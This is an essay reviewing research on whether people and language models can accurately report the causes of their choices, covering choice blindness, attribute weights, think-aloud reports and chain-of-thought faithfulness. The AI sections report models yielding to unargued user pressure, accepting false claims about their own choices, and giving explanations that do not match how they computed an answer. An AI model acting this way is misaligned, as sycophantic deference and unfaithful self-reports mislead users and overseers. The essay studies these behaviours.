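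Participants reported 56% of the swapped photographs and 60% of the swapped faces at the time. Their pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when they said nothing. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. In the photograph experiment, people identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported and wrongly picked 3% of the unswapped pairs. Grassi and colleagues treat such cases as silent detections and estimate that they make up about 65% of the unreported swaps across both experiments.

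Ten people never mentioned a swap during the photograph experiment, but nine of them said afterward that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Others suspected they had pressed the wrong key. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", but still gave reasons for choosing the picture.

The 65% comes mostly from the photographs. With faces, which the original study used, people later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. But faces are hard to remember, and people picked out only 53% of the swaps they *had* reported. One can roughly correct for this by assuming that people remember swaps they noticed but did not report as well as those they reported, and that they pick out unnoticed swaps only as often as they wrongly pick ordinary pairs (9% of the time). If *p* is the share of unreported swaps that people noticed,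 then 0.29 = 0.53*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*), so *p* is a little under a half. The same calculation for the photographs gives about 96%. Both estimates could be too high, because some people may not have realized that a picture had been wrong until they saw the sheet.

The pupil measurements are harder to interpret. In the face experiment, people's pupils also widened on swaps that they neither reported nor picked out later. People may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their pupils may have responded to a mismatch they did not notice. Researchers disagree about what an earlier pupil study found. Grassi and colleagues cite it for wider pupils on unreported swaps, whereas Vogel says that pupils hardly differed between these trials and ordinary ones, and counts the study as evidence against silent detection.

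Vogel's own experiment is better evidence that some people miss the swap. It gave 200 people online a button to press if they had preferred the other face. Half knew that swaps would occur and were told to catch them. They still missed 24% of the swaps, compared with 58% among people who had no warning. Reluctance to speak up can hardly explain the 24%, though careless clicking might explain some of it. The difference between the two groups could be because people without a warning noticed swaps but didn't report them, or because they paid less attention.

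Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out a fear of saying that something odd was going on. But most of the silent participants in the photograph experiment gave a different reason for keeping quiet. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments with real cards. People holding the card they apparently pointed to can't blame a computer for showing the wrong picture, so they may doubt their own memory instead.

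### Helping people remember the choice

People who miss a swap may still remember what they chose. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a ten-point scale, then were shown some of their ratings altered by three points. They objected to 41% of the altered ratings. Later, they correctly recalled their exact original rating in 52% of the cases where they had objected and 43% of the cases where they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. They gave the altered rating only about 3% of the time. Sagana and colleagues acknowledge that people may have rated the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings.

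Petitmengin and colleagues tried to help people recall making their choice before showing them the swapped photograph. They repeated the original experiment with 30 people, but after one of the three swaps the interviewer handed over the photograph face down. The interviewer then spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the participant recall the moment of choice, asking what they had looked at first and what happened next, but never why they had chosen the face. The participant turned the photograph over only after this interview.

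Participants detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after this interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it. Both figures include swaps that participants reported only at the end of the experiment, in some cases after learning about the trick. They noticed 8 of the 25 swaps immediately on turning over the photograph, compared with 5 of the 48 without the interview.

The interviewer had swapped the photographs and knew which were wrong, and this knowledge could have affected how people reacted. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts and found no hints about the faces, but transcripts do not record tone of voice or facial expression. Describing a face at such length also helps people memorize it.

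A larger limitation is that people can notice a swap if they remember which face they chose, even if they don't know why they chose it. The guided interviews produced an average of 2,900 words about choices that had taken about three seconds. One participant described mentally laying one face over the other, like a tracing, to compare them. The participant may have done this, but detecting the swap does not confirm it.

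### What is left of the confabulation claim

If a participant notices the swap but makes up reasons to keep the experiment going, the explanation is insincere and so is not confabulation. The 13% detection rate therefore does not mean that people confabulated on the other 87% of swaps.

Some people may also have changed their minds. If someone comes to prefer the second face after seeing it, their reasons may be true of the new preference, although they are wrong to think they had it all along. Taya and colleagues found some evidence of such a shift: shortly after the experiment, people's preference for the face they had originally chosen was weaker if the researchers had swapped it. But on average the preference had not reversed, and two weeks later the difference was gone.

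Confabulation is clearest in people who did not notice the swap and explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. They are wrong about which face they chose and about what caused the choice. There are probably fewer such people than the first experiment suggested, but Vogel's results make it likely that there are some.

Eight of the ten participants who never mentioned a swap in the photograph experiment said that they had given reasons for the picture they had not chosen. They knew it was the wrong picture, but the raters found no sign of this in the reasons they gave. If people can knowingly defend a choice they did not make, a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a speaker knows what caused a choice.

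### Swapping the responses of an AI

AI developers often train language models on people's choices between two responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people doing this work would notice if their choices were switched. Each of 50 paid annotators read 20 pairs of AI responses online and chose the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu showed the annotator the rejected response on the next page, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it.

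The annotators objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Wu then used language models to classify each justification by which response it was about, and checked the classifications by hand.

| What the annotator wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that matched the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
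| Remarks too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One annotator chose an answer explaining that Lucifer's name "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

Only 42 of the 200 justifications clearly defended the wrong response, even though annotators did not object to 91% of the swaps. More justifications matched the response the annotator had really chosen, which Wu takes as a sign of implicit memory. Some of these annotators may instead have decided what to write before the page changed and barely looked at it. In either case, they were giving reasons for their real choice.

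Some annotators probably noticed swaps here too without saying so. Wu found some form of awareness in 40% of the annotators, and nine people who had not objected to any swaps described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Wu also tested 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of responses. For each pair, the model chose a response and explained why. The experimenter then replied as if the model had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate.

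Nine of the models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 first called a response "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same response as clear and relevant after the experimenter said that the model had preferred it.

In another version of the test, the models first gave only the label of the response they preferred, so the conversation contained no reasons for them to reread. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false statement rose from 1.5% of trials to 51.7%. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models and fell in one, while six still rejected almost every false statement. Wu concludes that some models had caught the error by comparing the experimenter's words with their own written reasons, while others had reread the two responses.

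However, the label showing which response DeepSeek-R1 had chosen was still in the conversation, yet the model went along with the experimenter about half the time. A label may be easier to overlook than a paragraph of argument, or the model may give it less weight than what the user says.

The models were also more likely to accept the false statement when their preference was weak. Similarly, people in Grassi and colleagues' experiments reported fewer swaps when they were less confident. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with an earlier human annotator's choice, which does not directly measure the model's confidence.

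Social pressure had a much larger effect. In this condition, the experimenter correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models that received the correct version of this test, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. The experimenter always favoured the rejected response and gave no argument for it, so few of these changes can have been well founded. But giving in is different from choice blindness, because a model can defer to a user who prefers A while still being able to report that it chose B.

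### Rereading is not remembering

The best models caught nearly every false statement and the annotators missed most of the swaps, but their tasks were different. The annotators had to remember their choice because they had no record of it in front of them. The models' earlier answers were still in the conversation, which a model processes again each time it replies, so a model only had to compare the false statement with what it had already written.

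A different model, or a person who had never seen the responses, could also catch the error by reading the first answer in the transcript and seeing that the choice had been B. So by Nisbett and Wilson's observer standard, catching the error is not evidence of introspective access. Similarly, an annotator who had forgotten their choice could catch the swap by reading their own note that said "I chose A because it mentions Venus."

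If the experimenter deleted the model's first answer and then asked which response it had chosen, the model could compare the two again and name the one it now preferred. It would often be right because it would tend to make the same choice twice, so the question would not test its memory. Sagana and colleagues' participants may have done something similar when they "recalled" their ratings. The six models that kept rejecting false statements when they had given only a label could have read the label or judged the responses again.

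A person can remember a decision without having written anything down, because making it left a trace in the brain. An ordinary chat model carries over only the text of the conversation from one reply to the next. When it processes that text again, it may reconstruct some of the internal activity that led to its choice, but it can detect that the user has named the wrong response without doing so. It could correctly reply that it chose B and still be unable to predict whether it would have chosen A if the responses had appeared in the opposite order.

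## Reporting the weights behind a choice

Someone choosing between two homes to rent knows that size, noise and the kitchen all matter to her, but she may not know how much each one counted. In *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested whether people can report the weight of each feature, or attribute, which is how much it counts in their choices. They estimated each person's weights separately, so a group average could not hide people who reported accurately, as it could have in Nisbett and Bellows's study of job applicants.

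In each of three experiments, 300 Americans made 100 choices online between two options with nine attributes. Two experiments used imaginary homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and the attributes included viewers' ratings of the plot, dialogue and cinematography. Participants in that experiment had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. After making their choices, participants in all three experiments rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

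They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

- deciding on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered
- noting which option was better on each attribute, but not by how much

Weighing everything in full, or using one or more of these shortcuts, gives six possible methods.

### How choices reveal weights

Suppose a renter considers only three attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and weighs them in full. The value of a home to her is then

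value = (weight of size × size) + (weight of quiet × quiet) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen)

and she prefers the home with the higher value. In the invented choices below, the homes are equal on any attribute not mentioned.

| Home A is better by | Home B is better by | She chooses | So the weight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on size | 0.5 on quiet | A | size is greater than that of quiet |
| 0.3 on size | 0.8 on quiet | B | quiet is more than 3/8 that of size |
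| 0.4 on size | 0.6 on quiet | A | quiet is less than 2/3 that of size |
| 0.2 on quiet | 0.6 on kitchen | A | kitchen is less than 1/3 that of quiet |

Weights of 0.8 for size, 0.4 for quiet and 0.1 for the kitchen fit all four choices. Other weights also fit, but each further choice narrows the range.

Real people are less consistent, so the researchers assumed that the more one option's value exceeds the other's, the more likely a person is to choose it. They then looked for the weights and the method that best explained all 100 choices. When they tested this procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they already knew, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts more than 80% of the time.

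To score a report, they calculated the correlation and the average gap between the weights a person stated and the weights they had recovered. The table shows the scores for three reports the renter might give.

| | Size | Quiet | Kitchen | Correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights recovered from her choices | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | | |
| Report that is slightly low throughout | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
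| Report that overstates quiet | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Report that swaps size and quiet | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

### How accurate people were

People's reports were far better than chance in all three experiments. The main difference between the two experiments with homes was that the second generated new pairs for each participant.

| | Homes, first experiment | Homes, second experiment | Films |
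|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have identified the right method about 17% of the time. People who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who hadn't. So they knew something about their method, but much less than about their weights.

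About half the participants in the experiments with homes had relied on a single attribute. They could get a perfect correlation just by naming it, which is much easier than reporting nine weights. But excluding these participants lowers the averages only a little, so they do not account for most of the accuracy.

The researchers also described the experiments with homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three of them made. Senior faculty were the furthest off, predicting 0.32. But the scientists' average prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

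Individuals varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how introspective people considered themselves did not predict who would be accurate.

### Observers who saw every choice

A chooser could have inferred her weights from her own choices or from common beliefs about what renters want, and an observer could do the same. The researchers therefore recruited 600 observers, 421 of whom passed the quality checks, and matched each with an earlier participant. The observer saw all 100 pairs of options and, for each pair, was shown the chooser's pick and clicked on it too. Observers then answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Unlike the choosers, they earned more for accurate answers.

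The observers still did worse than the choosers. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to identify the right method.

This counts against the strong form of Nisbett and Wilson's view, in which people are right about the causes of their judgments only when a theory that anyone could apply happens to fit. The comparison was also stricter than the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed, because these observers had seen every choice.

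Nisbett and Wilson could reply that the choosers had private knowledge of the content of their thoughts, not of the process that produced their choices. A renter who told herself "I'll just take the quieter one" will remember that thought, and Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know their own plans. This may explain many of the accurate reports, especially from people who used a single attribute. But only 15% of people in the film experiment relied on one attribute, and the choosers' advantage over observers was larger there, so such simple rules probably do not explain all of that advantage.

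Choosers might also know things about themselves that don't come from observing the choice. Someone from Manhattan, for example, may know that she tolerates small homes more readily than most people do. If such knowledge explained the choosers' advantage, observers who resembled the chooser should have done better, and people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have reported more accurately. Neither was true. Morris, Carlson and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to change people's weights with a subtle visual cue and see whether they can report the change.

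The conditions also favoured accuracy. Participants saw the attributes in a table, were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and were later asked about each attribute by name. People choosing a real home do not get a list of everything that might influence them.

The experiment also did not test people on anything outside the list. The fitted models had no weight for an option's position on the screen, and the researchers excluded anyone who had chosen the same side more than 80% of the time. A participant could therefore have reported all nine weights perfectly while being unaware of a tendency to choose the option on the left. The results are compatible with those from the stocking study, where shoppers would never have listed the cue among their reasons.

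### Why other studies found less accurate reports

The decision scientists' low prediction had some basis in earlier research. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) puts the usual correlation between weights measured in different ways, such as from reports and from choices, at 0.40 to 0.70. In the paper's four studies, people chose between imaginary high schools and then said what percentage of their decisions depended on each attribute, such as the graduation rate. The average correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Parents of high-school-aged children did no better than a general sample. If people had chosen by the weights they stated, 16% to 21% of their choices would have been different.

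Part of the difference lies in what the correlations measure. Morris, Carlson and colleagues calculated one for each person, to see whether she knew which attributes mattered more to her and which mattered less. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated one for each attribute across people, to see, for example, whether those who said they cared most about the graduation rate really did. If nearly everyone cares more about graduation rates than about parents' ratings of a school, a person can score well on the first measure by knowing what most people care about, but that knowledge won't help on the second.

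The schools study also had only 14 choices per person from which to estimate seven weights. To allow for the resulting error, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always chose by the weights they stated. In three of the studies, the average correlation between these simulated people's stated and estimated weights was only 0.77 to 0.79. Real people's correlations were well below that. But the simulated people never made careless choices, so the highest correlation real people could have reached was probably lower too.

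Another problem with many older studies is that they assumed everyone weighs all the attributes in full. According to Morris, Carlson and colleagues, only 40% of their participants did. Under Newell and Shanks's relevance criterion, researchers should not ask people to report weights they never used. The newer method largely avoids this by first identifying how each person chooses.

### Giving a model weights to report

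With a language model, researchers can create the weights themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo, and drew five weights at random for each, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 examples of each shopper's choices, none of which stated the weights.

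The models learned to choose in roughly the intended way. The weights recovered from their new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine being Macbeth and say how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without stating a choice. These reports correlated with the recovered weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

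The models could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the conversation. They could not have guessed the weights from common sense either. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not seen the examples, the answers correlated with the recovered weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

Reports became more accurate when the researchers trained the models further on the correct weights for half the shoppers. When tested on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers then tried 100 new shoppers for whom the models had learned no special weights, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models made these choices based on what they already assumed about each character. Training raised the accuracy of these reports from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

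This transfer is useful but harder to interpret. The first set of shoppers had arbitrary weights, so the model had to draw on what it had learned about those shoppers. For Valjean, general knowledge about the character could guide both the choice and the report. A model might describe its weights correctly by inferring what Valjean would want, just as the participants in Nisbett and Bellows's study could draw on shared beliefs about intelligence. The researchers also tested only attribute weights, so the gains may not extend to other processes.

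Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth might also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences without examining how they choose. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise distinguish stored self-knowledge from monitoring a decision as it happens. A person who says "I never rent near a main road" may also be drawing on stored self-knowledge.

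### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that learning to choose does not automatically teach a model to describe its choices, since the two abilities need not improve together. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and tested the largest one at different points in its training.

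| Training steps | Choices and intended weights | Reports and weights recovered from choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model first learned to make good choices and later became able to report the weights behind them accurately, although its training never included such reports. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose just as well, but their reports never became accurate. In two of them, the reports correlated negatively with the weights, which the researchers cannot explain.

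The delay does not always occur. In Google's Gemma 4 models, the accuracy of reports either rose along with the choices or stayed low. The large Qwen model also reported fairly accurately throughout training when the researchers let it reason in writing first.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. The researchers switched off the effects of training in one layer after another to find out what had changed in the large Qwen model. By step 3,000, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. They suspect the processes that put preferences into words can use this information only if it arrives early enough. Another experiment supports this idea, because a mid-sized model could not report accurately when they trained all 40 layers but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

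They then compared the parts of a model that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match, the average was 0.34 for 32 accurate reporters and 0.08 for 32 inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reports came partly from the same learned information as the choices. However, the two groups' scores overlapped too much to classify a single model reliably. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but has a different source from the choice.

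Training on reports can create this problem. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning that taught a model to report an internal signal in a way that did not depend on the signal. The researchers corrected this by altering the signal during training so that the right answer changed with it. So the gains that Plunkett and colleagues found do not by themselves show that training improved access to the process behind the choice.

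### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

The original models that guessed Macbeth's weights resembled Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who had only general knowledge. A stricter observer control trains two models on the same examples of how one of them behaves. If that model then predicts its own behaviour better than the other does, it may have private knowledge of itself, which researchers call privileged access.

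In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts, and found that these models predicted their own answers better than other models trained to predict them. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model could do this by working out its answer and then reporting some feature of it. This would give the model private knowledge of what it would do, but not of why it would do it.

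A model also resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it might predict itself well without introspection. An identical twin might predict your choices well without any access to your mind. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found models were better at predicting models similar to themselves, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves. The experiment on homes and films checked for a similar problem by testing whether observers did better when they were demographically close to the chooser. They did not, but sharing someone's age and background is a much weaker resemblance than the one between related models.

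Two tests from 2025 found no self-advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgments matched their own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The other test, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), concerned temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. One model wrote a sentence, and then it and other models judged whether its temperature had been high or low. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures.

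More recent evidence is mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict its answers to similar questions, such as a medical question in which only the patient's age has changed. An explanation that raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 84% removes 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, which counts as a gain of 20%. For the 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

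Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access to self-knowledge. But two models may give the same answer for different reasons, so a model matched to another on one answer is more like an observer who has seen one of the chooser's 100 decisions than a well-informed one. The explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.2, for instance, let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

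Outsiders with more information have often done at least as well as the model itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used records of their own past behaviour to predict how they would behave on new tests. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. The models may still have private knowledge, because an outsider that is better at interpreting evidence can beat a model that uses its private knowledge badly. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that success at explaining a model depended at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether it was explaining itself.

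Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reduced this difficulty by using two models of about the same size and having each predict both itself and the other. The questions were about whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses when two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 such questions about themselves, and trained separate copies on the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

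Li and colleagues had found a self-advantage in the same two models, using hints. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their results differ. The self-advantage may be fragile, or their more varied questions may have required more training before any private knowledge could make a difference. A model must first learn how it generally behaves, and another model can learn this just as well from the same examples.

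*Introspective Coupling* (2026) provides some evidence of private knowledge using a different design. Researchers trained models on a fixed set of explanations while the models' behaviour drifted away from what the explanations described. The models ended up predicting their new behaviour better than the behaviour they had learned to describe. An outsider with only the original explanations would have had no evidence of the change.

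A simple program can also serve as the observer. In an earlier experiment, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a basic classifier predicted the labels just as well from the words in the input alone. When Singh's team made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. The models had apparently been classifying the text, not their own activity. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models on a different task, reporting a change that researchers make directly to the models' internal activity, and found that they did no better than chance.

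## Thinking aloud while solving a problem

Most people in the studies above explained a judgment after making it. A language model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so the closest human counterpart is what someone says while working on a problem. Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) proposed a theory of when researchers can rely on such reports.

The theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the few things, perhaps four, that a person is attending to at any moment. People can say aloud whatever is in it. They can't report how they recognize a face or recall a familiar fact, because only the results of these processes reach short-term memory. Someone who adds 3 and 4 can report the two numbers and the answer, but nothing in between. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 may be able to report 315 (7 × 45), 450 (10 × 45) and the total, 765. With practice a skill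 becomes automatic and its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so a novice can sometimes describe steps that an expert can't.

Speaking should affect performance only if it requires extra thinking. Saying a thought that is already in words should change nothing. Putting an image into words takes time, so it may slow the person down. To give reasons, people may have to work out something they would not otherwise have thought about. In one study that Ericsson and Simon review, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for every move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards.

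Delay makes reports worse because the contents of short-term memory can disappear within seconds once attention shifts. Only some of them reach long-term memory, and people may fill the gaps by inference.

### A different reading of the earlier failures

Ericsson and Simon argue that in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, participants were asked for information that had never been in their short-term memory. For example, a participant who saw only one version of a story cannot remember how the other version would have felt.

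They also point to a neglected detail of Maier's two-cord experiment. People who said the solution had come to them in a single step did not report the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. Ericsson and Simon take this to mean that people forgot the hint if it led straight to the solution. The pattern may be partly circular, though, because anyone who remembered seeing the cord move would naturally describe that as a step.

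The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson already accept that people know most of what Ericsson and Simon say they can report, such as their plans and intermediate results. A listener can learn most of someone's method for working out 17 × 45 from the intermediate results, but when an anchor has shifted an estimate, there may be no intermediate result to report.

### What a think-aloud instruction asks for

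A proper think-aloud instruction asks people to say what they are thinking as they work, without explaining or justifying it. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) told students to think aloud, and said "Please tell me what you are thinking" if they fell silent for more than a few seconds. Students needed this reminder only about once every 50 trials.

What people say during a task usually matches what they do. One early experiment seemed to show a mismatch, but guessing can account for it. People sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. They put about 72% of the cards in the correct pile, but stated a correct or nearly equivalent rule on only 48% of trials. Guesses are right half the time, so if *k* is the share of trials on which people knew the answer, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.72, and *k* is about 44%. They therefore stated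 a suitable rule at least as often as they knew where the card went. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Think-aloud reports can also contain steps that people would not recall later. In a 1937 study of block puzzles, people sometimes felt that a solution had come to them suddenly, but their earlier remarks always showed how it had developed. Omissions are harder to interpret. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that such a record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". People tend to go quiet when a problem gets hard, so reports often lack the parts that researchers most want.

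### Whether speaking changes performance

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), though it tended to slow people down. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved their performance, and both results fit the theory.

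An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, thinking aloud made no significant difference to accuracy across the four tasks together. But it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and raised it by 20 points when they chose between two gambles. It had no significant effect on anagrams or on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns.

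Ericsson and Simon's theory can explain why thinking aloud harmed addition, because speaking may interfere with keeping partial sums in mind. It does not predict that thinking aloud would improve choices between gambles. Students had to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. The first is worth 0.32 × 6.90 = $2.21 on average and the second 0.54 × 4.30 = $2.32. Perhaps speaking led students to multiply instead of relying on a rough impression. But each comparison was between two different groups of six students, so some of the difference could be due to ability.

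Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found another exception, in which thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's matrices. It seems sensible to follow Russo and colleagues' advice and compare people who think aloud with a silent group on the task being studied, rather than assume from the theory that speaking has no effect.

### What people say about their mental arithmetic

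When asked how they solved a simple sum, adults usually say either that they remembered the answer or that they worked it out, for instance by counting up from 5 to solve 5 + 3. *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (Metcalfe, 2010) reports that Canadian university students work out up to 40% of basic additions.

Researchers often check these reports against solution times and errors. In *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, people had to use a particular method, and remembering the answer was faster than breaking the sum into easier parts, which was faster than counting. When people choose their own method, they are also faster and make fewer errors on the sums whose answers they say they remembered.

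This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because easy sums are quick and people are more likely to know the answers by heart. Someone could find 8 + 7 hard and assume that they had worked it out. *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies* describes a study by Grabner and De Smedt that partly addresses this problem by recording electrical activity in the brain. Even among large sums, activity differed between those that people said they had remembered and those they said they had worked out, so the reports contained information beyond the size of the problem. People might still have inferred their method from how long they took on each sum, which an observer could also do by timing them.

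People's reports of how they solved a problem also change when their method probably changes. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes experiments in which people judged whether sums such as 7 + 4 = 12 were correct. When they also had to do a second task or speak irrelevant words, fewer of them reported counting and more reported remembering. Counting usually relies on inner speech, so people would plausibly abandon it when they could not talk to themselves.

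Instructions can bias the reports too. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found that people solving sums reported remembering the answer more often when the instructions favoured remembering, and working it out more often when the instructions favoured that. The instructions may also have changed how people solved the sums, in which case the reports could be accurate but would describe a method the experimenter had encouraged.

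Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol proposed a measure that would not depend on people's own reports. After people did a sum, they were shown a number and asked whether it had been part of the problem. The researchers reasoned that a long calculation would weaken people's memory of the original numbers and so slow their answers. Metcalfe tested this by sometimes asking whether the number was odd or even, which requires no memory of the sum. The table shows how much slower people were after adding two large numbers than after comparing them with a third.

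| Question after the sum | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Was this number in the problem? | 390 milliseconds |
| Is this number odd or even? | 162 milliseconds |

Difficulty switching tasks after a hard sum may therefore account for about two fifths of the delay. In a further study, Metcalfe found that the measure missed the effect of at least one factor known to change people's methods, and concluded that the measure was not worth repairing. Eye movements may be a better check. According to *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of eye-tracking studies, where people direct their attention reflects the methods they use.

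Even an honest report may not show how someone solved a simple sum. Some psychologists think adults solve sums like 3 + 4 by very fast automatic procedures rather than by remembering the answer. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, neither process would leave any steps in short-term memory, so people would say "I just knew it" in both cases.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

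The model's explanation, though, described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Ericsson and Simon list "general knowledge on how one ought to do these tasks" among the things people may draw on when describing their methods, and the model's explanation looks like a similar case. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

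The model in this example gave its answer before describing a method, so the example does not show that a model's written calculations are false. If the model had instead begun by writing "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1", that step could have influenced the answer, because a model generates each new word from all the text so far. But it might not have, since the model can reach 95 without writing the step. To find out, an experimenter has to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

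### Testing whether the written steps matter

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several such tests. Its example is 5!, which is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, or 120.

| Change to the text | Example | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Stop after "5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5" and ask for the answer | If the model still answers 120, it did not need the remaining steps |
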